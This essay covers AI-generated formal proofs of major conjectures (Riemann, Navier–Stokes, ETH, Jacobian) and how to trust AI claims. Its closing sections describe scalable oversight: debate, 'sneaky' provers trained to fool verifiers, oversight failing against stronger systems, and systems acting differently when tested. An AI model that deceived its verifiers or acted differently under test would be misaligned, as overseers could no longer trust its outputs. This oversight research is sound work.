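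A fast check also requires the author to release every part of the proof. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down without any outside force. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the proof came with about 600,000 lines of Lean, but that its numerical part had not been released, so outsiders could not check the whole proof the same way.

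### What has happened since

The shorter proof appeared on 25 November, five days after the original. Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, rewrote the 17 million lines as a compact edition of about 76,000 and a more readable one of about 300,000. The compact edition is not much longer than Gonthier's 60,000-line proof of the four-colour theorem, and a determined specialist could read it. The theorem statements are identical to Alpöge's, so nobody had to examine them again.

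Explaining the argument is going more slowly. Rubinstein used Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini to write a draft account for the zeta function, which had reached 164 pages by 21 November and 265 pages the next day. The draft derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality. It reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses but doesn't prove any of them outright, so readers have to trust the Lean proof for the hardest part.

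Other mathematicians began using the theorem without waiting for an explanation. Thousands of published results that assumed the Riemann hypothesis now hold without that assumption, as long as their own proofs are correct. New papers also build on it. Pintz (2026), in *A consequence of the classical Lindelöf Hypothesis for the density of zeros*, starts from a consequence of the Riemann hypothesis that limits how large the zeta function can get on the line with real part 1/2. From this he derives a limit on how many zeros a large class of other functions can have far to the right of that line.

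Alpöge had predicted that the method would extend to the zeta functions of other number systems. *Progress toward proving the Extended Riemann Hypothesis* (Cook, 2026) reports that the company Axiom Math has proved part of this, for "totally real" number systems. These come from adding a root of a polynomial whose roots are all real. Adding √2 qualifies because both roots of x² − 2 are real, but adding the cube root of 2 doesn't, because x³ − 2 also has two complex roots. Axiom's paper is early evidence that people or AI systems can learn the method from the Lean code, and not only that the theorem is true.

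The Clay Mathematics Institute responded on 4 December. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the Riemann hypothesis the "most classical and compelling" of the prize problems. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the institute considers the proof historic but is withholding the prize until mathematicians understand it. The three conditions in the prize rules don't mention understanding, so the institute seems to treat it as part of the general acceptance they require.

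The two-year wait after publication has probably not started, because a note on a personal website and an archive of code are unlikely to count as publication in a recognised outlet. Even if a suitable paper appeared this month, the institute could not award the prize before December 2028.

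## Getting an explanation out of a verified proof

The Clay institute is waiting for mathematicians to understand a theorem they already accept as proved. Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with kernels doesn't show which of its ideas matter most, how much of the code is unnecessary, or which other problems the method might solve.

Mathematicians had met the same difficulty in OpenAI's October release. It included a proof, with Lean code, of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems it is hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximation. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof for many years. Her husband, Scott Aaronson, quotes her first reaction to the text in *The Mathocalypse* (2026): "It feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics."

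### Understanding or correctness

In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn published an article criticizing speculative mathematics. They cited as an example the work of William Thurston, who had conjectured that every three-dimensional space breaks up into pieces with standard geometries and proved this for a large class of spaces. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people often quote Thurston's reply without remembering that he was defending his own work.

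Thurston's *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) argues that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand and think about mathematics, and that theorems are only part of this. He compares a list of theorems to the printout of the first 10,000 primes that beginners at a computer make and then find they didn't want. He thought the quarrel over the four-colour theorem arose because people wanted to understand the proof, and had little to do with doubts about it. He slightly understated those doubts, since some mathematicians did worry about computer errors.

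Thurston's best evidence is what happened to his first subject, foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He quickly proved several dramatic theorems, and within a couple of years mathematicians were advising students to avoid the subject because he was "cleaning it out". He believed that plenty of good questions remained. He blamed his papers, which recorded conclusions without the background a newcomer needed, and his assumption that other people only wanted answers. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he sent informal notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and many of them ran seminars on the notes.

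Jaffe and Quinn warn in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that Thurston, as a mathematician of extraordinary power, should be careful about generalizing from his own experience. Informal channels may have been enough for him, but most people need a proof they can rely on. Hales, who spent years on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, says that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its reliability "in support of science and civilization".

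The proof of the Riemann hypothesis already meets Hales's standard, because anyone can build on the theorem, but most of the work needed to meet Thurston's remains. What happened in foliations also suggests a risk that students will leave number theory before anyone has learned much from the proof, though that account is one man's recollection of one field. Thurston's papers left out too much for newcomers, while the Lean code includes every step but doesn't show which ones are important.

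Thurston also thought that mathematics is reliable mainly because people think critically about ideas, and only secondarily because they check formal details. As an example, he wrote that experts had quickly come to believe Wiles's proof on the strength of its main ideas. The theorem was true, but the proof had a gap. Katz's questions had exposed it about two months before the journal received Thurston's essay in October 1993, and Wiles had not yet made it public.

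### Three results, digested to different degrees

On the day of the Riemann announcement, Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, ordered three new AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them. All three came with Lean code, so formal checking doesn't explain the order in his *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Tao ranked a proof by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu first because it has a paper that people can read. It shows that the Euler equations can break down without an outside force. He put the proof for the Navier–Stokes equations, also without a force, next. He called its paper "technically human-readable" and its strategy broadly clear, but said it still needed proper writing. He put the Riemann proof last because it existed only in Lean.

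The strategy for Navier–Stokes shows how understanding part of a proof can help a reader. The strategy is to look for a flow that keeps turning into a smaller, faster copy of itself. In these equations, a copy half the size moves twice as fast and lasts a quarter as long. If the first stage takes one second, the next ones take 1/4 and 1/16 of a second, and so on. Infinitely many stages fit into 4/3 seconds, and the speed grows without limit as that time approaches. A computer finds a flow that nearly does this, and the last step is to prove that an exact one exists close by. A reader who knows only this outline can already see that the error estimates in the last step need the closest reading.

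Nobody can yet summarize the Riemann proof this well. In his announcement, quoted by Kakaes, Alpöge predicted that others would simplify the proof massively, "likely immediately". The compact edition of the code came within days, but it is still far too long for anyone to hold in mind. The neuroscientist Tony Zador suggests in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that people feel they understand a theory when it is small enough to run in their heads.

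Zador also used Claude to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof spanned the equivalent of 12 fields, the most of the five, and 29 percent of the links between its steps connected different fields. The sorting was rough, but it suggests why no single specialist can explain the whole argument.

### What Scholze learned from his own theorem

Formalizing a proof sometimes produces an explanation of it. Peter Scholze worked out the main theorem of the Liquid Tensor Experiment in one week in July 2019, almost entirely in his head. According to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math*, he wasn't sure it was right, because the argument had so many interacting parts. In December 2020 he challenged Lean's users to formalize it.

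About a dozen people, led by Johan Commelin, worked on checking Scholze's proof. By 29 May 2021 they had verified the part that worried him most. Commelin's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022) announced that they had finished the whole theorem on 14 July 2022.

Scholze's *Liquid tensor experiment* states the theorem in full. It uses a measure of size that depends on a number p, which is at most 1. With p = 1/2, for example, you might call a point (x, y) small if √|x| + √|y| is at most 1. Then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are small, but the point halfway between them, (1/2, 1/2), isn't, because the sum there is about 1.41. A region that leaves out points between its members is not convex, and many standard tools fail on it.

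Scholze's proof gets around this by replacing the real numbers with series that have whole-number coefficients. When he issued the challenge, he didn't know why this worked. The team then had to formalize Gordan's lemma, a standard fact about whole-number solutions of linear inequalities. For instance, every pair of whole numbers (x, y) with y between 0 and 2x is a sum of copies of (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2). Scholze wrote on Buzzard's blog in June 2021 that seeing how much convex geometry this required made him realize that his proof turns a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex one about whole numbers. Commelin also found a simple, explicit replacement for an ingredient whose existence had been proved using much heavier theory.

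Scholze learned both of these things because people spent months working out what each step needed, and he answered their questions. Bhavik Mehta, then a graduate student, spent a week on Gordan's lemma alone. Scholze could not have learned them from Lean's final confirmation that the proof was correct. AI agents could probably formalize the theorem in days now, but someone would then have to study their code to get the same insight.

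### Simpler proofs of the Exponential Time refutation

Explanations came much faster after AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition has a form such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that better algorithms could only reduce the exponent to some fixed fraction of n. OpenAI announced an algorithm that beats this limit, with a Lean proof, and Anthropic released its own.

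Within two days Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow praises them for aiming at simplicity instead of the best possible bound, and suggests starting with O'Donnell's. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they call elementary and self-contained. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reproduces their statement that the main ideas behind the constructions were their own, although they used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem and explore approaches.

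People who read the algorithms closely also learned things that the Lean code doesn't contain. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) describes a recursion in which each level squares the number of nodes and divides the exponent by a constant factor. If that factor is √2, which would fit the final running time, then four levels starting from 2 nodes reach 65,536 nodes and divide the exponent by 4. Dividing it by 8 takes two more levels and about 10¹⁹ nodes. The saving grows without limit, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but it grows extremely slowly.

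The same paper estimates that no algorithm of this design beats the older ones on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. For comparison, the observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's main algorithm is just an exhaustive search until the number of variables reaches 2 to the power of ten billion, a threshold that OpenAI's paper doesn't give.

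Hundreds of published results had assumed the hypothesis, and their authors needed to know what they could still claim. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues at MIT, 2026) shows that a weaker hypothesis can support the usual kind of argument. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm reduces the exponent to n raised to a fixed power less than 1, such as n⁰·⁹. Reaching n⁰·⁹ would mean dividing the exponent by n⁰·¹, which for large enough n is more than any of the new algorithms achieves.

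### Turning AI's ideas into a paper

Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song explained their proof before they published it. Their work was on minimum spanning trees, which are sets of links that connect a whole network with the smallest total weight, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. A simple method takes the links from lightest to heaviest and skips any that would close a loop, but sorting a million links takes about 20 comparisons per link. For decades, computer scientists looked for a method that uses no randomness and keeps the work per link below a fixed limit, however large the network.

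Three researchers posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026) on 23 November. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) quotes their account of how they found the algorithm. They say the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra. They first verified the argument carefully, then simplified and clarified it. Because they checked it themselves, they had to understand it before they could vouch for it.

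The best earlier method was already within a factor of 4 of the goal for any network that could exist. The new theorem therefore matters mostly for what people can learn from it about the problem, so an unreadable proof would have been much less useful.

### Testing whether authors understand

Authors now have less reason to explain a theorem before they announce it. Fortnow observed in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that people use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a result before they write it up properly.

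Some institutions have begun to ask separately whether people understand a proof. The preprint server Hexagon labels Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) with "Human understanding: some parts". The abstract separately reports the Lean formalization.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each submission to its 2027 edition to include a video in which an author explains the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The rules allow AI use but limit each author to five submissions. Even so, the public list had 1,665 entries in November, about twice the usual number. If each video lasted ten minutes, watching them all would take almost 280 hours. An author could also rehearse a script that an AI system wrote.

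Live questions are harder to prepare for. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) describes a proposal by a group of theory faculty that hiring committees consider any work a candidate produced before July 2026 plus at most three works from then on, and test how well the candidate understands them. The limit leaves time for detailed questions and removes the incentive to produce dozens of papers with AI.

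Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that new and compelling "motivated explanations" earn academic credit similar to the credit for proving open problems. Thurston complained in 1994 that mathematicians gave too much credit for theorems.

### Understanding as a check

Someone who understands a proof can compare it with what mathematicians already know. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof, with Lean code, of Leslie Valiant's conjecture about two similar formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables follow the same pattern, with some minus signs in the determinant and none in the permanent. Mathematicians have quick ways to calculate a determinant, and Valiant conjectured that the permanent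 has no comparable shortcut using only addition and multiplication.

As Aaronson explains, this can't be true in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0. Adding and subtracting are the same there, so the permanent equals the determinant. A valid proof must therefore contain a step that fails when 1 + 1 = 0. If a reader finds that every step still works, the proof is wrong, even if nobody can locate the error.

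Other theorems, known as barriers, show that whole styles of argument can't prove that a calculation is hard. Aaronson thinks the new proofs escape the best-known barrier because they end with diagonalization, an old technique that the barrier doesn't cover. He doesn't yet know how they escape a second one. Both proofs have Lean code, so his uncertainty is no reason to doubt the theorem, but comparing a proof with earlier theorems can still expose a mistake in a formal statement. If Lean had accepted Valiant's conjecture for every number system, anyone who knew the exception would have suspected the definitions.

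Understanding can also show that an apparent conflict isn't real. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT needn't give a faster one for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of n cities. Computer scientists can translate the travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT, but Fortnow points out that the translation adds too many variables. A simple version uses one for each pairing of a city with a position in the tour, which makes 10,000 for 100 cities. Even if the new algorithm cut the exponent to a tenth of the number of variables, it would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, while the best existing method for tours needs roughly 2¹⁰⁰.

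Judging how these results bear on open questions also takes an expert who understands the results. If P ≠ NP, no truly fast algorithm for 3-SAT exists. Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent after the October refutation, then raised it to 96 after the proofs of Valiant's conjecture.

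## What carries over to other claims by AI systems

People mostly ask AI systems about things other than theorems, such as whether a program is safe to run, what an experiment showed or what will happen next year. Checking the answer can take minutes or decades, and sometimes nobody can check it.

### Answers anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which take a point and return another point whose coordinates are polynomials in the original ones. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near each point, with a minus sign if it reverses orientation. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map sends all nearby points to different places. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Ott-Heinrich Keller gave the conjecture its current form in 1939. He proposed that if the determinant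 is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first one.

On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample in three dimensions on social media. He credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude with work leading to the map, which sends (x, y, z) to (a, b, c):

```
a = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
b = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
c = 2x − 3x²y − x³z
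```

The map sends all three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. Then a is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, b is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and c is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Since three points have the same image, the map has no inverse.

The determinant is −2 everywhere. A computer algebra program will confirm this at once, and you can also check it by hand. Where x isn't zero, let q = 1/x and r = y + 1/x. The formulas become a = r² + rq − cr³ and b = 4r + 2q − 3cr². Changing from (x, y, z) to (r, q, c) has determinant −x. Changing from (r, q, c) to (a, b, c) has determinant 2(2r + q − 3cr²) − r(4 − 6cr), which simplifies to 2q, or 2/x. The determinants of successive steps multiply, so the result is (−x)(2/x) = −2. The determinant is a polynomial, so it is also −2 where x is zero.

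The same substitution explains the collision. Eliminating q gives cr³ − 2r² + br − 2a = 0, a cubic equation for r, so one output can come from three inputs. The slope of the cubic at r is 2q, which is zero at a double root. So as two roots merge, x = 1/q goes to infinity, and the two inputs never meet at a point where the determinant would have to be zero. Terence Tao gives a geometric version in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), based on the three ways of splitting a cubic polynomial into a linear factor and a quadratic one.

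Finding the map was much harder. Tao notes that a brute-force search was unlikely to succeed. The determinant could have had 1,329 non-constant terms, all of which had to cancel, and each of the three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Still, Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* quotes a 2017 message-board remark that a smart undergraduate might write down a counterexample.

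In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked the map in Isabelle and extended it to every higher dimension by leaving the extra coordinates unchanged. The two-dimensional case is still open. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* describes asking Claude, a couple of days after the announcement, what mathematicians had believed about the conjecture beforehand. Claude replied that no counterexample existed. The mistake did no harm, because nobody needed Claude's opinion to check the formula.

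The origin of some numbers used in cryptography was almost as easy to check. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that each curve came from a "seed" that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without explanation. Some people suspected that the NSA had tried many seeds until it got a curve it could break. The usual story was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made the seeds by scrambling a joke sentence along the lines of "Bob and Jerry rule" and then forgotten the wording.

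*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an internal version of Claude where the seeds came from, without mentioning that story. In under half an hour, Claude found that they came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock.

Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer, wrote his own program to test this and reports the starting times in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). If you start the generator from 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997 and take 20 bytes at a time, the 1,842nd result is the seed of the curve P-256. The match can't plausibly be a coincidence, because two years contain about 63 million seconds, and 10,000 candidates for each second would give only about 600 billion possible outputs,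 against more than 10⁴⁸ possible seeds.

Deciding whether the curves contain a backdoor takes more argument. The best-known way of planting one needed about 70 bits of freedom in choosing the seed, or 2⁷⁰ options. Valsorda calculates that even if the NSA had been free to pick any second in 1997 or 1998, it would have had barely 30 bits. He still can't explain why about half of the valid seeds never appeared in the standard, but his estimate allows for that.

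### Claims with a formal statement

A formal proof can also show that a program meets its specification on every input, which testing cannot do. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose verification Gerwin Klein and colleagues described in 2009. The program had about 8,700 lines of C. The proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, and it assumed that the compiler and hardware worked correctly.

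AI systems should greatly reduce the work of proving that software meets its specification, as they have for proofs in mathematics. But someone still has to read the specification and decide whether it describes a system worth having. The formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes four lines, while the most abstract specification of the seL4 kernel took around 4,900. Misleading statements are therefore a bigger risk in software than for famous conjectures, which many experts have examined.

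Checking the code also doesn't check the explanation that comes with it, as Bastounis and colleagues found with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Programmers who rely on an AI system's account of its verified code could be misled in the same way.

### Claims without one

Most claims by AI systems don't come with a formal proof that a kernel could check. People can test a forecast only by waiting, and one outcome gives little evidence about whether a probability was right. Suppose an AI system puts the yearly risk of some disaster at 1 in 1,000 and the real risk is 1 in 100. There would still be a 37 percent chance of a century without the disaster, compared with 90 percent if the forecast were right.

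An experimental finding is easier to test, since another laboratory can repeat the experiment. But repeating it may take as much time and money as doing it the first time, so a system that proposes hundreds of findings a week would soon produce more than laboratories could test.

A claim that an AI system is safe covers every situation the system might meet. One clear failure refutes it, much as three points refuted the Jacobian conjecture, but nothing comparable can confirm it. If 10,000 random tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the 95 percent confidence level. That limit holds only if the tests resemble real use and the system behaves the same way when it is being tested.

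### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Some claims would be easy to check if the people making them released the evidence. On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They had told the US government first. They said the weaknesses were mathematical and posed no immediate threat to the public, and that the newer post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected.

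Government agencies vouch for part of this. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, citing discoveries that AI companies had disclosed. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the announcement and also quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said he had been briefed and that the matter was urgent for anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery "new" and "valid". But his agency learned of it from its US partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*), and the public can't tell how much of the analysis the British repeated.

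There are good reasons to believe the companies. They are competitors who reported similar findings, and both now plan to replace their own cryptography in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, which is expensive. But outsiders have only the testimony of parties that have been talking to one another, and can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. Britain has kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems.

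The origin of the NIST seeds makes a deliberately planted weakness in those curves implausible, but it doesn't rule out a weakness in the mathematics that all such curves share. A formal proof that cryptographic code is correct doesn't rule that out either, because it shows that the code does the right calculation, not that the calculation is hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that the calculation is hard to reverse for any of the standards in wide use. People trust those standards and their replacements because they have survived attacks. On 30 November Anthropic had published a theoretical quantum attack on the replacement standards. The companies say that attack has nothing to do with the new findings.

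Most organisations don't have to settle the question, because governments already wanted them to switch. If the weaknesses turn out to be minor, the organisations will have switched a few years early.

### Convincing a weaker checker

A company that could break a signature scheme could prove it without explaining how. An outsider would create a new key and a message, and the company would have to forge a signature, which anyone could check. But attackers would then learn which scheme to work on. The test also wouldn't work if the attack were faster than expected but still too slow to carry out.

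This exchange is a simple interactive proof, an idea that Shafi Goldwasser, whom the joint statement cites, defined with Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff in 1985. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with very little, who may ask questions chosen at random. An honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, but no prover has more than a tiny probability of convincing it of a false one.

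The verifier can check far more this way than it could compute itself. Suppose a prover claims that the values of 2xy + x + 3y, with x and y each 0 or 1, add up to 12, when the real total is 0 + 1 + 3 + 6 = 10. The verifier asks for a formula giving the subtotal for each x. The true formula is 4x + 3, but the prover sends 4x + 4, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 12. The verifier picks a random x, say 5. The prover is now committed to a subtotal of 24, when the real one is 23, and has to send a formula in y whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 24. It might send 12y + 6, while the true formula is 13y + 5. The verifier then picks a random y, computes the original expression itself, and compares the result with the prover's formula. The two formulas agree only when y is 1, so any other choice exposes the false claim.

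With 100 variables, the sum would have 2¹⁰⁰ terms, too many for any computer to add up. The verifier would need only 100 rounds and one evaluation of the expression. If it chose each number from a trillion possibilities and no variable appeared with a power above 3, the chance of it accepting a false sum would be at most 300 in a trillion.

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed this method, and in 1990 Adi Shamir used it to show that interactive proofs cover exactly the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. These include deciding which player can force a win in many board games, where there are too many lines of play to write out.

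In a probabilistically checkable proof, the prover writes the proof in a special form, and the verifier reads only a few randomly chosen bits of it, with no conversation between them. The PCP theorem, which Sanjeev Arora and several colleagues proved in 1992, says that any proof a computer can check in a reasonable time has such a form. The new proof is longer, but the verifier reads the same number of bits however long it is. A correct proof always passes, and any supposed proof of a false statement fails at least half the time. After 20 independent tests, a false statement has less than one chance in a million of getting through.

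This would have helped the referees of the Kepler conjecture, because an error in one of a thousand inequalities is easy to miss by sampling. The special form spreads any error across the text, so almost any sample is likely to hit it. But someone can rewrite a proof this way only if it is already complete enough for a machine to check, so the theorem wouldn't have helped with Mochizuki's papers and doesn't help with claims that have no exact statement.

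### Debate and prover–verifier training

Researchers have tried to extend these ideas to questions that people judge in ordinary language. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. A debater who defends a false answer has to make a false claim somewhere. The opponent points to it, the two argue about that claim alone, and the dispute narrows until the judge can settle it directly. In an idealised model with perfect debaters, a judge with limited computing power can settle the same class of problems as Shamir's verifier.

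Experiments have given encouraging results on narrow tasks. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about short stories that the judges couldn't read. Judges that were weaker models chose the right answer 76 percent of the time and human judges 88 percent, compared with 48 and 60 percent without a debate. The judges could rely on quotations that a program had matched against the story, so some of the evidence in the debates was easy to check.

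Oversight seems to become less reliable as the gap in ability grows. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) used results from four oversight games to estimate how often a weaker system would successfully oversee one 400 Elo points stronger. In chess, a player with that advantage scores about 10 points out of 11. The estimated success rate was 51.7 percent for debate and between 9 and 14 percent for the other three games, which included finding a backdoor hidden in code. These rates fall further when the system being overseen is even stronger.

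Theorists also found a flaw in the idealised model. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains an error nobody can locate, so the honest one may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to say where the argument fails, as happened to Carlos Simpson with Voevodsky and Kapranov's theorem. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a protocol that reduces the problem, and proved that it lets an honest debater win with about as much computing as its opponent. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then picks an estimate to dispute, and they repeat the process on that claim. The estimator only has to avoid being wrong in a way that the prover can exploit, and doesn't have to find the error.

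Their theorem assumes, roughly, that small changes in the estimates don't change the overall answer. Long deductions often violate this assumption. If an argument has 1,000 independent steps and each is 99.9 percent likely to be right, the whole argument has a 37 percent chance of being right. If each step is 99.99 percent likely to be right, the chance rises to 90 percent. No judge can reliably tell 99.9 percent from 99.99 percent, which is a good reason to keep using Lean for proofs.

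Prover–verifier training is meant to make a model's answers easier to check. In a 2024 OpenAI experiment, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues trained a strong model on school mathematics problems. They rewarded it for getting a small verifier model to accept correct solutions in a "helpful" role and wrong ones in a "sneaky" role, while the verifier was trained to tell the two apart. When the researchers instead trained a model only to get the right answer, people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging its solutions. Prover–verifier training made solutions easier for people to judge, but the model solved fewer problems. The method also needs training problems with known answers, and nobody has shown that a model trained this way would write checkable solutions to research questions whose answers are unknown.

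### Formal safety guarantees

Some researchers want to prove that AI systems are safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes an approach with three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate might put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

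An AI system might control a pump that must keep a drug below 10 milligrams per litre of blood. In a simple model, the level settles at the dose rate divided by the rate at which the body clears the drug. If the pump never gives more than 20 milligrams an hour, and every patient clears at least 2 litres of blood an hour, the level can't settle above 10. Lean would accept a proof of this. But the assumption about clearance can be false, and a patient with failing kidneys who clears only 1 litre an hour would reach 20 at the maximum dose rate.

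In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols, and no proof can establish that the symbols match the physical world. For example, researchers had formally proved the security of the handshake that protects Wi-Fi connections, yet in 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke it by making devices install the same key twice. The proof was valid, but its model did not specify when a device installs a key.

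Dalrymple and colleagues accept that people have to examine the model and the specification. Their best reply is that a proof shows which assumptions it depends on, just as Lean lists the axioms a proof uses. A doctor who reads the pump's certificate knows to measure how fast the patient clears the drug. This reply works well for a pump, a bridge controller or software. It is much less convincing for a general assistant that talks to millions of people, because nobody can write down a model of everything it might affect or an exact definition of harm.

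### Which lessons transfer

The most useful habit to take from mathematics is separating finding an answer from checking it. It doesn't matter how Claude came up with the Jacobian map, and the same should be true of a drug candidate or a fix for a program. People can often ask an AI system for an answer in a form that is easy to test, such as an input that makes a program crash instead of an opinion that the program has a bug.

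People can also write the claim themselves before the system starts work, as the writer of a Comparator challenge file does. Researchers already register what they will measure before a drug trial begins. Registration matters more if an AI system analyses the data, because the system can try thousands of comparisons and report the one that came out well.

Independent checkers also help outside mathematics, but as with proof kernels, they help less when they share errors. Two AI reviewers trained on similar text are likely to make similar mistakes, so a second laboratory with different equipment is a better check than a second model.

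Other lessons depend on exact statements. A kernel's acceptance of a proof covers every case of the theorem, including ones nobody thought of, whereas tests of an AI system cover only the cases that someone ran. Formal results can also build on one another through thousands of layers without losing certainty, while doubt grows with each layer when the conclusions are only probably right.

In 2025, Marie Buhl, Irving and colleagues sketched how a developer might argue, on the basis of debate, that an AI system is safe to use in research. Their argument holds only if the system has become good at debating, good debating implies that it is mostly honest, it stays honest once people are using it, and the setting tolerates some errors. Theorems about debate are mainly relevant to the second condition. The others are claims about a particular system and how people use it. Unlike a theorem, which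 needs checking only once, they can stop being true when the developer updates the system or gives it a new task, so someone has to check them again after each such change.
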